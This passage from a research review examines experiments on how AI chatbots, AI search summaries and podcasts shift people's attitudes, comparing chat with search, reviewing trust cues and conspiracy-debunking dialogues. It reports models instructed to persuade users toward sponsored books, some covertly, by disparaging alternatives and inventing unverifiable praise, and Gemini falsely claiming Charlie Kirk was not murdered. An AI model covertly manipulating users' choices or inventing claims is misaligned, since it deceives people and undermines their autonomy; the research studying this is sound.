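The liberal framing had a similar effect on liberal, moderate and conservative readers. The conservative framing had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative. The default summaries are closest to what people get when they ask a chatbot a plain question, but the evidence that they have an effect is the weakest. Their effect was significant in the whole sample but not within the liberal, moderate or conservative groups. The smaller size of these groups could explain the lack of significance, but Shu and colleagues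 also ran Bayesian analyses, which can weigh the evidence for no effect, and found moderate support for no effect in each group. The overall effect is probably real but very small.

Wikipedia is a sensible baseline because many people would otherwise read it. But its text may differ from GPT-4o's in much more than political slant, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of slant. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions is cleaner, because the same model wrote both under opposite instructions. Readers of those two versions ended up 0.31 points apart.

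Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, had half expected to find no effect. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the effects were modest and that summaries of well-known events, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, would probably have had none, because people already hold firm views about them. This agrees with the ranking experiments, where shifts were much smaller for familiar candidates, and partly with the results of Xu and colleagues, where benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, but harm summaries didn't clearly show this pattern.

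*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) also used an unfamiliar subject, ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The experiment independently varied whether the information favoured or opposed the voting system and whether the AI's tone was neutral or highly flattering, so it can separate the effects of content and tone. The slant of the information had a strong effect on attitudes. Flattery had a smaller effect of its own, and people who had come across ranked-choice voting before were less affected by both.

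Its result for trust is the reverse of the summary experiment's. People with more prior trust in AI were less susceptible to the slant, but people who assumed that machines are more objective or accurate than humans were more susceptible. A general question about trust may be too vague, since it can measure experience with AI tools as well as deference to them.

Syracuse University hosts a chat tool on the same topic with the same four combinations of stance and flattery, plus a control condition. Users are asked to have three to five exchanges with an assistant that retrieves passages from either favourable or unfavourable sources. This is probably the tool from the experiment. If so, the researchers fixed the sources and the tone but let the assistant's wording vary.

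### The same sources as a results page and a podcast

Prewritten material can also be audio. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) showed people a search results page and played them an AI-generated podcast based on the same sources. They made 18 podcasts in advance with Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into spoken conversations. Each of the six topics had one supporting, one opposing and one balanced podcast. Half of the 483 Americans in the final sample saw the results page first, and the other half heard the podcast first. Everyone rated their attitude on a seven-point scale before, between and after the two.

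Wang and colleagues report that people changed their attitudes more if they heard the podcast first (d = 0.10). This looks like a mistake, because in their statistical model that figure is the difference between the two groups before they had seen or heard anything, and the terms for how order affected later change were not significant. The initial difference was probably due to chance.

The table rearranges their figures by medium and shows how far people's attitudes moved during each stage, compared with those of people who got neutral content. A positive number means people became more favourable to the statement under discussion.

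| Stage | Supporting content | Opposing content |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, heard first | +0.64 (p = 0.04) | −0.44 (p = 0.13) |
| Podcast, heard second | +0.17 (p = 0.40) | −0.51 (p = 0.02) |
| Results page, read first | −0.16 (p = 0.46) | +0.35 (p = 0.20) |
| Results page, read second | −0.28 (p = 0.09) | −0.17 (p = 0.39) |

All four podcast figures point in the direction of the slant. Three of the four results-page figures point the other way, and none is significant. This is probably because the slant was created differently in each medium. Every results page had five results for the statement and five against, and only their order changed. For the slanted podcasts, the researchers told NotebookLM to focus on the sources that took one side. Draws and colleagues, whose search results were reused for three of the six topics here, had already found that order alone made no difference on a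 balanced page.

With eight comparisons and two p-values just under 0.05, this pattern is suggestive at best. It also does not show that audio persuades better than text. To test that, researchers would need to compare the podcast with its own transcript, or with a written summary that used the same sources.

### Links, confidence marks and source lists

Fixed text lets researchers change what surrounds an answer without changing the answer. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) collected real AI summaries from Google for nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and showed them to 4,927 people representative of US adults. Some participants saw the text presented as AI search and others saw the same text presented as traditional search, so the study could isolate the effect of the label, which the raw milk experiment could not. Other groups saw the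 AI version with links to references, coloured marks for the model's confidence, ratings from other users, or an explanation of how AI search works.

People were less willing to share the text if they thought an AI had written it. They also reported trusting it less, but this was the only result that lost statistical significance when Li and Aral checked their findings against random reshufflings of who had been in which group.

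Adding references raised both trust and willingness to share, with no detectable difference between valid links and invented or broken ones. Participants could have checked the links by clicking on them. This result would be hard to establish without control over the text, because in a live system answers with bad links would often be worse in other ways too.

Confidence marks lowered trust. According to the paper's summary, this happened whether the stated confidence was high or low, but the design doesn't support that. Trust fell further in the version that marked only low-confidence passages than in the one that marked both low- and high-confidence passages. No version marked only high-confidence passages, so high-confidence marks could have raised trust but been outweighed by the low-confidence ones. High ratings from other users led to more trust than low ratings, and the explanation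 made no difference on average.

Li and Aral measured trust and sharing, so their experiment cannot show whether a link or a coloured mark changes what someone believes about gun control or vaccines. A person may rate an answer as trustworthy because it confirms what they already thought. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured people's beliefs before and after an AI response, and found that they moved towards the ends of the scale when the task was to check a fact. A question about trust would not show that change.

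He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, measured changes in agreement. They gave 394 people a chatbot that searched the web. It either showed no sources or showed them in a list that users had to expand, in cards that appeared when the mouse moved over a citation, at the foot of the answer, or in a sidebar. Participants held at least four exchanges on a topic such as universal health care and then wrote a short essay.

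Their log of mouse movements helps explain why invented links work as well as real ones. People moved the mouse over source cards about 27 times on average when the sources were at the foot of the answer and 24 times when they were in the sidebar, compared with about 4 and 5 times in the two layouts that hid them. But they rarely opened a source. The average number of clicks per person ranged from 0.32 with the pop-up cards to 0.85 with the expandable list. If hardly anyone opens the links, a broken one is unlikely to harm an answer's reputation.

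People's agreement with the topic's claim also changed more with the sidebar than with no sources. This finding needs replication because He and Liu tested four layouts on many outcomes and adjusted for things that happened after assignment, such as how often people clicked and how long the answers were. The layout can influence some of these, so adjusting for them can distort its estimated effect. A live model also wrote the answers, so people in the same arm read different text. Repeating the experiment with saved answers would remove that noise, but participants could no longer ask their own questions.

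### Replacing a conversation with a passage

In March 2026, *Science Advances* published an experiment relevant to every design that uses a fixed passage in place of an interactive tool. The abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, describes two preregistered studies with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Afterwards, the attitudes participants expressed had moved towards the assistant's position.

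The researchers also showed people similar suggestions as static text, which influenced them less than the interactive assistant did. So the information in the suggestions doesn't explain all of the assistant's effect. People may also have come to see the arguments as their own after writing them into their essays. An experimenter who used only the static text would have measured a real effect but underestimated the assistant's influence.

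A second difference is that warnings that work on a page of results may not work in a tool that people write with. Alerts about biased rankings substantially reduced the shift in Epstein's experiments, but telling people before or after the writing task that the assistant was biased did not. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

However, the best evidence on conversation points in the opposite direction from the evidence on autocomplete. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. In the second of two experiments, with 903 participants, some people then discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, some received a single message from it, and a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. The reduction in belief held up when the single message replaced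 the dialogue.

This doesn't show that a prewritten passage would have worked as well. The model wrote each message on the spot, in reply to the particular theory and reasons that the participant had given. Costello and colleagues removed the back-and-forth but kept the adaptation to the individual, whereas a prewritten answer removes both. To separate the two, a study would need a live dialogue, a single tailored message and a general passage on the same topic. If D, T and P are the average changes in belief in these three arms, then

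D − P = (D − T) + (T − P).

The first term on the right is the effect of being able to go back and forth, and the second is the effect of tailoring. For conspiracy beliefs, D − T appears to be small. T − P might still be large, since people believe the same theory for very different reasons and a general rebuttal can easily miss a particular person's reason.

The autocomplete study supports treating results from fixed passages as a lower limit on what live writing tools could do, but in other settings a fixed passage may have a larger effect than a live assistant. Researchers can make a fixed passage as one-sided as they like and show it to every participant. In a live conversation, a sceptical user can ask for the other side's arguments, and an assistant with no instruction to slant its answers will usually give them.

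Showing every participant a prewritten answer also removes their choice of whether to ask. As an invented example, suppose 30% of people would ever ask a chatbot about raw milk, and a certain answer would move them by 0.1 points because most have already read about it. The other 70% would never ask, but would move by 0.5 points if they read the answer. An experiment that shows the answer to everyone will find an average shift of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38 points. If only those who ask see it, the average shift across the population is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 points. If the people who ask are instead the ones who have not made up their minds, the experiment could understate the effect on them. This matters less for AI summaries on a results page, which appear whether or not anyone wants them, although people still choose the query.

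In exchange, other researchers can reproduce the exposure exactly. Anyone with the saved summaries can repeat the raw milk experiment on new participants, in another country or ten years from now, even if GPT-4o is no longer available. They can also delete a single sentence from a summary and see whether the effect remains. If a replication with a live assistant failed, it would be hard to tell whether the original result was a fluke or the company had updated the model.

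A saved answer is also only one of many the model could have given. Shu and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-4o summarise a wide range of similar events, and found that its default framing tended to be liberal there too. That supports their claim about how the model usually frames events, while the experiment itself measured how two of its summaries affected readers. Later models may frame the same events differently, so the claim about GPT-4o will become outdated much sooner than the finding that framing can change opinions.

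## Search and chat over the same closed set of documents

Saved answers don't let participants ask their own questions. To allow this while still controlling the sources, researchers can have a search engine and a chatbot draw on the same closed set of documents. Sharma and colleagues ran the clearest experiments of this kind, which tested whether chat makes people more likely to look for information that supports what they already think.

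Their chatbot ran on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Models have improved greatly since then and people have had much more practice talking to them, so the results may not apply to today's chatbots. The design is still worth studying because it shows what a shared corpus controls and what it doesn't.

### The corpus and the three tools

The topics were whether the US government should provide universal health care, whether sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with federal immigration officers) should receive federal funding, and whether student debt should be easier to cancel. For each topic, the researchers collected 47 documents from sources they considered trustworthy. Two of the researchers judged 18 to be in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

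In the first study, researchers randomly assigned each of 115 Americans one topic and one of three tools. Forty used a search engine that showed the title and first 200 characters of each matching article, and they could open any article in full. Another 38 used a chatbot that answered in its own words from passages it retrieved from the same documents. The other 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral.

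Participants had to enter at least three queries and then write an essay of 50 to 100 words. They rated their attitude to the topic before and after. Finally, they read two new articles, one that supported their original view and one that opposed it. They rated how much they agreed with each article, how much they trusted it and how extreme they found it.

The main measure was confirmatory querying, which is the share of a person's queries that lean towards their existing view minus the share that lean against it. Someone who enters three queries leaning towards their view and two against scores 60% − 40% = 20%. Two researchers who had not been told which tool people used each coded a fifth of the 391 queries. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), so one researcher coded the rest. They coded the essays' 794 sentences the same way.

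The coders could probably often tell which tool a query was written for, since people write to chatbots in full, conversational sentences. The search query "student loan forgiveness" expresses no opinion, but the same person might include one when writing a full sentence to a chatbot. So part of any difference in confirmatory querying could come from people saying more about their views to the chatbot, even if they want the same information from both tools.

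### Queries, attitudes and essays

| Average | Search | Chat | Chat with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Attitude change towards original view (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Essay sentences for minus against original view | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Agreement with like-minded minus opposing article | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Trust in like-minded minus opposing article | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

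Confirmatory querying was significantly higher in both chat arms than with search (d = 0.76 without links and 0.60 with them). The absolute difference is small. Chat users entered about 3.5 queries each, so a score of 15% means they entered roughly half a query more for their own side than against it.

People can search in this way without trying to prove themselves right. When Leung and Urminsky asked people why they had chosen their search terms for a food or drink, only 8% said they wanted to confirm what they already believed. Excluding these people barely weakened the correlation between belief and query.

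Attitudes and essays did not differ between the three tools in Sharma and colleagues' study. This is weak evidence that the tools have the same effect, because the arms were small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in attitude change between plain chat and search runs from about −0.3 to +0.4 points. With 38 people in each arm, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.65. The AI summaries about raw milk and fluoride shifted attitudes by around 0.25, and this study would most likely have missed an effect of that size.

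Chat users responded to the two new articles in a more one-sided way than search users. The gap between their agreement with the like-minded article and with the opposing one was about a point larger. This is the strongest statistical result in the study (p = 0.002), and it would remain significant after a strict correction for the six outcomes tested. The evidence for a larger gap in trust was weaker, and the difference in perceived extremeness was not significant.

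The larger gap in agreement is hard to interpret because attitudes didn't change. Perhaps chat made people more receptive to their own side without altering the position they reported. But people rated these articles only at the end, so the arms might have differed from the start. People who strongly supported or opposed a policy would show a large gap, and with 38 people per arm, chance could easily have put more of them in the chat arms. The researchers adjusted for prior attitude, but if they entered it as a position between opposed and supportive, the adjustment would not capture how strongly people held their views. They could check this with their existing data by adjusting for each person's distance from the middle of the scale.

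What people read may explain why the essays were so similar. Search users opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't, so 58% of these clicks went to their own side. Chat users spent 117 seconds on answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds on answers that didn't, so 60% of that time went to their own side. Search users wrote almost perfectly balanced queries but seem to have favoured their own side when choosing what to open. If so, counting only queries makes chat look worse than it was. However, clicks and seconds are different measures, and both varied hugely between people.

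Links made no detectable difference to any of these outcomes. People opened an average of 0.43 sources per session, about as rarely as in He and Liu's experiment. In that experiment, the sidebar that was associated with a larger change in agreement was also associated with less self-reported learning.

### Giving the chatbot a slant

In the second study, the researchers slanted the chatbot either towards or against each person's existing view. They recruited 148 new people for this and compared them with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbots in the first study, which makes 223 in total. (The paper's introduction says 213.)

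| Average | Chatbot agrees | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Attitude change towards original view | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences for minus against original view | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Agreement with like-minded minus opposing article | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

The neutral group came from the earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the slanted groups. The safest comparison is between the two slanted chatbots. People whose chatbot agreed with them asked far more confirmatory questions and wrote much more one-sided essays (d of about 0.7). They also showed a larger gap in agreement with the two articles. But the 0.19-point difference in reported attitude change was not significant.

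The essays may mostly reflect what people had just read. Anyone asked to write 50 to 100 words after a search will probably use the material in front of them, whether or not they accept it. The attitude question measures what people think more directly, but someone who starts at either end of the scale cannot move any further in that direction, so it may underestimate how much an agreeing chatbot strengthens people's views.

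Confirmatory querying is also harder to interpret here. A chatbot that agrees with someone might offer more arguments for their side, and the easiest reply is to accept. One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please." That query counts as confirmatory, but the chatbot's offer prompted it at least as much as the participant's own beliefs did. Researchers could analyse only the first query of each session to find out how people approach a tool before it has influenced them. This would help with the first study too.

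The researchers slanted the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots both by limiting their searches to one-sided and neutral documents and by prompting the model to take a side. Either could have produced the effects. Testing every combination of balanced or slanted documents with neutral or slanted prompts would separate them, but would require four versions instead of two. The researchers also weakened the slant after early trials, because a chatbot that only pushed its opinion failed to answer questions and people lost interest. So a more extreme slant might not have had a larger effect.

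People were bad at noticing a slant in their favour. On a scale where 3 means unbiased and higher numbers mean biased towards one's own view, they rated the agreeing chatbot 3.28 and the neutral one 3.05, not a significant difference. They rated the disagreeing chatbot 2.64, significantly lower than the neutral one.

### Did search and chat find the same articles?

A closed corpus is meant to give the search engine and the chatbot access to the same information. Sharma and colleagues go further, claiming that the chatbot based its answers on "the same set of articles that would be retrieved" by the search engine for the same query. This is unlikely, given how the two tools worked.

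The search engine used Double Metaphone, which turns words into codes for how they sound, so that a misspelt word can still match the correct spelling. The chatbot instead searched by meaning (semantic retrieval). If someone asks, "Isn't it unfair to people who already paid?", semantic retrieval could find an article about how debt relief treats former borrowers even if the article never uses the word "unfair". A search engine that matches words could miss that article and return one about unfair lending.

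Even when both tools found the same article, they showed different parts of it. Search users saw the title and the first 200 characters (about 35 words), which may be only an introduction, and opened the article to read its arguments. The chatbot could use a passage from anywhere in the article and combine it with passages from other articles. Unlike the search engine, it also took the earlier conversation into account and was instructed to be neutral, which may have led it to balance a one-sided question with arguments from the other side.

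The first study therefore compared search and chat as whole systems that used the same documents. This is still much better than comparing live tools, where nobody controls the sources, but it doesn't show whether the larger gap in agreement came from conversation, retrieval or synthesis.

Some evidence suggests that the breadth of information matters about as much in search as in chat. Leung and Urminsky also ran a search-engine version of their chatbot experiment on age and mental ability. The 770 participants saw either the results for their own query or a balanced set, and their average beliefs afterwards were 3.28 and 3.88, respectively. The difference of 0.60 points is close to the 0.58 between the narrow and broad chatbots. These were separate experiments with different texts, so they can't replace a direct comparison, but the results don't suggest that chat makes people less willing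 to take in balanced information.

### What the model already knows

GPT-4 had learned a great deal about health care and student debt in training, and it may have used some of that knowledge in its answers. If so, the chat arm had a source that the search arm lacked, and any slant in that knowledge would look like an effect of chat. An instruction to rely on the retrieved passages makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

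*From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a test that removes the retrieved documents but keeps the model and its instructions, including the instruction not to use its own knowledge. Any answer the model still gives must come from memory, and the rate at which this happens is called the leak floor. A second prompt then asks the model to answer from its own knowledge. If the model refuses under the first prompt but answers correctly under the second, the first prompt suppressed an answer it could give from memory.

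How much a model can answer from its own knowledge depends heavily on the questions. On two of the benchmarks in that paper, the model had no usable knowledge of the answers, while on another it could get most of its correct answers without retrieving anything. Questions about prominent political issues are probably closer to those in the last benchmark.

However, a strict instruction can stop a model from answering from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true passages unrelated to the question and told it to answer only from the documents. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no documents and a different instruction, it got 83.7% of the questions right, so it could answer most of them from memory.

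This is encouraging for closed-corpus experiments, but the test was easy in one respect. Each question had a definite answer and the passages were irrelevant, so the model only had to recognise that the answer was missing. In a conversation about student debt, the passages are relevant but incomplete. The model can add an example or give one argument more weight because of its training, and the answer will still seem to come from the documents. A test that only counts refusals would not detect these additions or shifts in weight.

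### A bookshop with random sponsorship

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, applies the closed-corpus design to shopping and comes closer to matching the information across arms. The 2,012 participants, who regularly read e-books, chose a book from a fixed catalogue of 5,495 titles using either a search engine or a chatbot. Both tools used the same semantic retrieval system, so both searched by meaning rather than by exact words.

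One in five of the books shown to each person was randomly chosen to be "sponsored". Sellers ordinarily choose what to promote, so a sponsored book might be a popular one that would sell well anyway. Here, the same novel could be sponsored for one person and not for another, so sponsored books were on average as good and as suitable as the rest. Someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Any rate above 20% is therefore an effect of the promotion, which can be measured within a single arm, without comparing it to another.

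The researchers also asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the tool had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The last column below shows the average score.

| Tool | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
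| Chat, sponsored books placed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat by itself made a difference of only 4.4 percentage points, which was not significant, although the confidence interval extends to 12.7. Telling the model to persuade raised the rate by a further 34.4 points. This suggests that a chatbot's instructions matter far more than the chat format.

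The two chat arms also differed in who wrote the book descriptions. When the chatbot only placed sponsored books first, people saw the catalogue's own descriptions, and when it tried to persuade, they saw descriptions written by the model. Because sponsorship was random, this difference is much less of a problem than it would be in most experiments. Even if people preferred the model's writing, better descriptions of every book would not make the sponsored ones more attractive than the others. The model had to treat sponsored books differently to push the rate so far above 20%.

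It did so partly by describing the alternatives less favorably. Caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of unsponsored books, and descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model used more of these tactics. But the researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones worked.

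Only 22.3% of people in the main persuasion arm reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the model tried to hide it. The figures for the two arms without persuasion imply that roughly one in ten people reported bias there too, and they did little better than chance at naming the sponsored books. Some people who reported bias in the persuasion arms may therefore also have been guessing, but those in the main persuasion arm named the sponsored books correctly 80% of the time, which suggests that most had noticed something real.

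Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the rate from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the change was not significant. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions about three weeks after the first three arms, so they did not randomly assign people between the two sets. This is unlikely to matter much, because both sets used the same platform and recruitment method. The result is still a reason to doubt that labels are enough to protect people, although the study can't rule out a modest benefit.

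Of the five models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate in the main persuasion arm (47.6%) and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest (67.9%). The differences between models were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but with only about 80 people per model, this doesn't show that the models were equally persuasive.

These results all concern what people chose, which can change without any change in belief. Someone who would be equally happy with three novels may take the one the chatbot recommends without believing it is better. The study's closest thing to a measure of belief was a question about how confident people were that their book was a good fit, and chat users were no more confident than search users.

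Salvi and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models produced real conviction, because people in the persuasion arms were just as likely as others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. That conclusion seems too strong. Between 30% and 39% of people kept the book, so most people in every arm chose a dollar over a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Many participants probably didn't care much which book they got. It should be harder to change someone's mind about health care than to influence a choice like this, so the 61.2% is a poor guide to how far a chatbot could shift political beliefs.

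### Checking that a closed corpus does its job

Researchers can determine what each person saw if they log every query, the documents retrieved for it in order, the passages given to the model, the full answer, and which articles people opened and for how long. They can then express exposure in the same unit for both tools, such as the number of words shown for and against a claim. Sharma and colleagues measured clicks in one arm and seconds in the other, so their comparison was only suggestive.

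Logs can show whether participants in different arms saw different material, but not how much of the effect that material caused, because participants choose what to open.

Researchers can compare two retrieval systems without recruiting more participants by running every query from both arms through both systems and counting the documents that the results share. If each system returns five documents and three are the same, the results contain seven different documents, and the overlap is 3/7, or 43%. Researchers should also compare the balance of opinion in the results, since two sets could share few documents but be equally slanted. Sharma and colleagues could do this with the 391 queries they coded.

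If the overlap is low, it would help to add a third arm, a search engine that uses the chatbot's retrieval system and shows the retrieved passages as previews instead of the opening lines. Comparing it with the chatbot would show the effect of synthesis and conversation, and comparing it with the original search engine would show the effect of retrieval and previews.

Search and chat users who share a retrieval system can still see different material if the queries differ. In the bookshop, search users queried the catalogue directly in their own words and got up to 50 books, while the chatbot wrote its own queries and got five books each time. Researchers could match the material completely by pairing participants and showing each search user the passages retrieved for a chat user, but the search user would no longer get results for their own question. People seem to tolerate this, judging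 by Leung and Urminsky's search page, which ignored what users typed.

Another option is to match the facts. *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, a Gizmodo article by the *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* researchers, describes an experiment in which the Google and ChatGPT results contained the same facts. In another, everyone used Google, and only the format varied between ordinary results and an AI summary. The experiments measured depth of knowledge, but the same method would work for belief. Participants can't, however, ask about anything the researchers didn't prepare.

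**Content from outside the corpus.** Removing the documents shows whether a model will answer from memory, but researchers also need to check the answers participants read. They can compare each claim with the passages the model received and mark it as supported, contradicted or absent. Salvi and colleagues coded the book descriptions in a similar way. They used three language models as coders and counted a tactic only if all three agreed, after checking the method against human coders on 75 descriptions.

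The results show that a model given a fixed catalogue can still make claims that go beyond it. In the main persuasion arm, plausible claims about a book's reputation that nobody could verify from the catalogue were 43 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare, and the difference was only 3 points. The invented or remembered praise was therefore part of the treatment. That is acceptable in a study of what a persuasive chatbot does, but in a study comparing interfaces it would give the chat arm information that the search arm never had.

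Researchers can also change an unimportant detail in the corpus, such as the year a policy began, and ask the chatbot about it. If the chatbot gives the real year, it is drawing on its training. Researchers can run this test and restore the correct year before the experiment starts, so no participant reads anything false.

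## Live assistants held to fixed instructions or a fixed set of facts

Instructed assistants generate their own wording, but the researcher sets their goal (talk this person out of a belief), their stance (argue that the answer is B) or the facts they can use. Much of the research that uses them is about conspiracy theories.

### Conspiracy theories about events still in the news

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could counter conspiracy theories within days of a shocking event, while the facts were still coming out. Their first experiment began three days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. The second began six days after the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. They analysed only the participants whose written comments showed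 at least some suspicion of a conspiracy, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

A language model condensed each person's comments into one statement, and the person rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100%. Half of the participants then discussed their suspicions with Google's Gemini, which was instructed to talk them out of conspiracy theories about the event. A quarter read 15 fact-checked pieces of information, and a quarter chatted with Gemini about whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone then rated their own statement again.

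Both events happened after Gemini's training data ended, so without help it might have invented details or failed to address the rumours people had heard. The researchers wrote a fact base into its instructions, using reports from major news organisations. They describe it as covering confirmed facts, such as the gunman's name and age; debunked claims, such as the rumour that the attack on Trump was staged; and unresolved questions, such as the gunman's motive. Marking the unresolved questions is important because a model instructed to persuade might otherwise sound certain about things investigators didn't yet know.

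In the Trump experiment, the fact base was Gemini's only source of information about the event. In the Kirk experiment, Gemini could also search the web to verify facts, and the fact base printed in the paper lists no debunked rumours. Giving a model a fact base doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In 34 conversations, Gemini's replies included the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, although its instructions described the killing. Seven of the people who received this claim were in the group the researchers analysed. The researchers rightly kept these seven in the analysis, because removing failed conversations from only one arm can make the arms differ.

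The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated chat about pets in the Trump experiment (d = 0.38) and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment (d = 0.37). It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact list, so the list lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the chat did.

The Kirk experiment compares dialogue with a list better than the Trump experiment does, because its list and the model's fact base used almost the same words. The Trump list did not include the debunked rumours, so Gemini had better material for an argument than people in the list arm saw. But even in the Kirk experiment, the dialogue differed from the list because Gemini could look things up, was instructed to make the strongest case it could, and replied to each person's own reasons.

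More people quit the dialogue than the other tasks. In the Trump experiment, 32 left the dialogue early, compared with three for the unrelated chat and none for the list. The researchers counted the beliefs of those who quit as unchanged. They also ran a stricter test that assumes the worst about who left. Under that test, the dialogue's advantage over the unrelated chat remained for people's own theories in both experiments, but its advantage over the list remained only in the Kirk experiment.

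Gemini had so little information about the man who shot at Trump that it relied less on evidence, and more on urging caution and asking people to check their sources, than it did in dialogues about long-established theories. In the Kirk experiment, it used much the same strategies as with older theories. The effects were nearly the same size in both experiments, so having few facts doesn't seem to have reduced the effect much, but the experiments also used different versions of Gemini.

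It is unclear how long these effects lasted, because neither follow-up asked about the original theory again. After a second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, the researchers asked 270 of the original believers about it. Those who had had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52). About a month after the Kirk experiment, 872 people answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier dialogue made no detectable difference to their answers (−0.5 points, 95% confidence interval −3.3 to 2.4). It lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but this shrank to 2.3 and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned. The Kirk follow-up was larger and preregistered, so the evidence that debunking one theory protects people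 against the next is weak. There is better evidence that the effect on the original belief can last. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on established theories in which the reduction persisted for two months.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* suggests that facts can change people's minds, even though the fact list performed poorly. Costello and colleagues created versions of the dialogue that each changed one feature, to find out which features it needs. The first eight rows of the table come from the first experiment, with 1,290 people and GPT-4, and the last three from the second, with GPT-5.2. All participants already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average rating of just over 80%.

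| Version | Question | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | Does the original effect replicate? | 10.9 |
| Model persuades without facts or reasoning | Is evidence necessary? | 3.8 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | Is persuasive intent necessary? | 11.6 |
| Model keeps its answers as short as possible | Are long answers necessary? | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | Must the AI seem neutral? | 9.1 |
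| Participants expect a debate | Must the exchange seem friendly? | 11.9 |
| Rated statement omits the person's own evidence | Do people give up only their specific reasons? | 13.3 |
| Participants rate belief before giving their evidence | Does giving evidence distort the first rating? | 10.3 |
| Standard dialogue (GPT-5.2) | Does the effect replicate with a newer model? | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | Is dialogue necessary? | 11.8 |
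| Chat about an unrelated topic | Would belief have fallen anyway? | 1.4 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard dialogue. The other versions in the first experiment very probably kept at least half of the standard effect. But these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. The experiment therefore shows that a large effect doesn't require long answers or an AI that seems neutral, but either could add a few points.

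The version in which people knew the AI's aim also tests for a demand effect, which should have made belief fall more. Belief fell slightly less in this version, but the difference was not detectable. This is decent evidence against a strong demand effect, although some people may have resisted because they knew the AI's aim.

The instructions changed more than the table shows. When GPT-4 was told to persuade without facts, it made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, down from about 13, but it also told more stories and appealed more to feelings. In 91% of its first messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. This may have irritated some believers. If so, the version without facts was weak partly because of what replaced the facts.

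The version with short answers had half as many words but only a third fewer factual claims, so it tests the effect of length better than it tests how much evidence people need. It also had much less rapport-building, as did the version that only informed people. Both worked about as well as the standard dialogue, so the effect probably does not depend on a warm manner.

Facts seem essential in these experiments, but a list of facts did almost nothing in the experiments on breaking news, probably because people need facts that answer their own reasons for believing. In the second experiment, a single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (credible interval 58% to 101%), so the back-and-forth contributed about a fifth. Replacing the dialogue with a general list removed 81% of the effect in the Trump experiment and 87% in the Kirk experiment. If the same proportions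 applied everywhere, about 60 to 65% of the effect would come from the differences between a tailored message and a list. This estimate is rough because the experiments used different models and theories. It also doesn't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of argument, because the lists reported facts without using them to rebut anything.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

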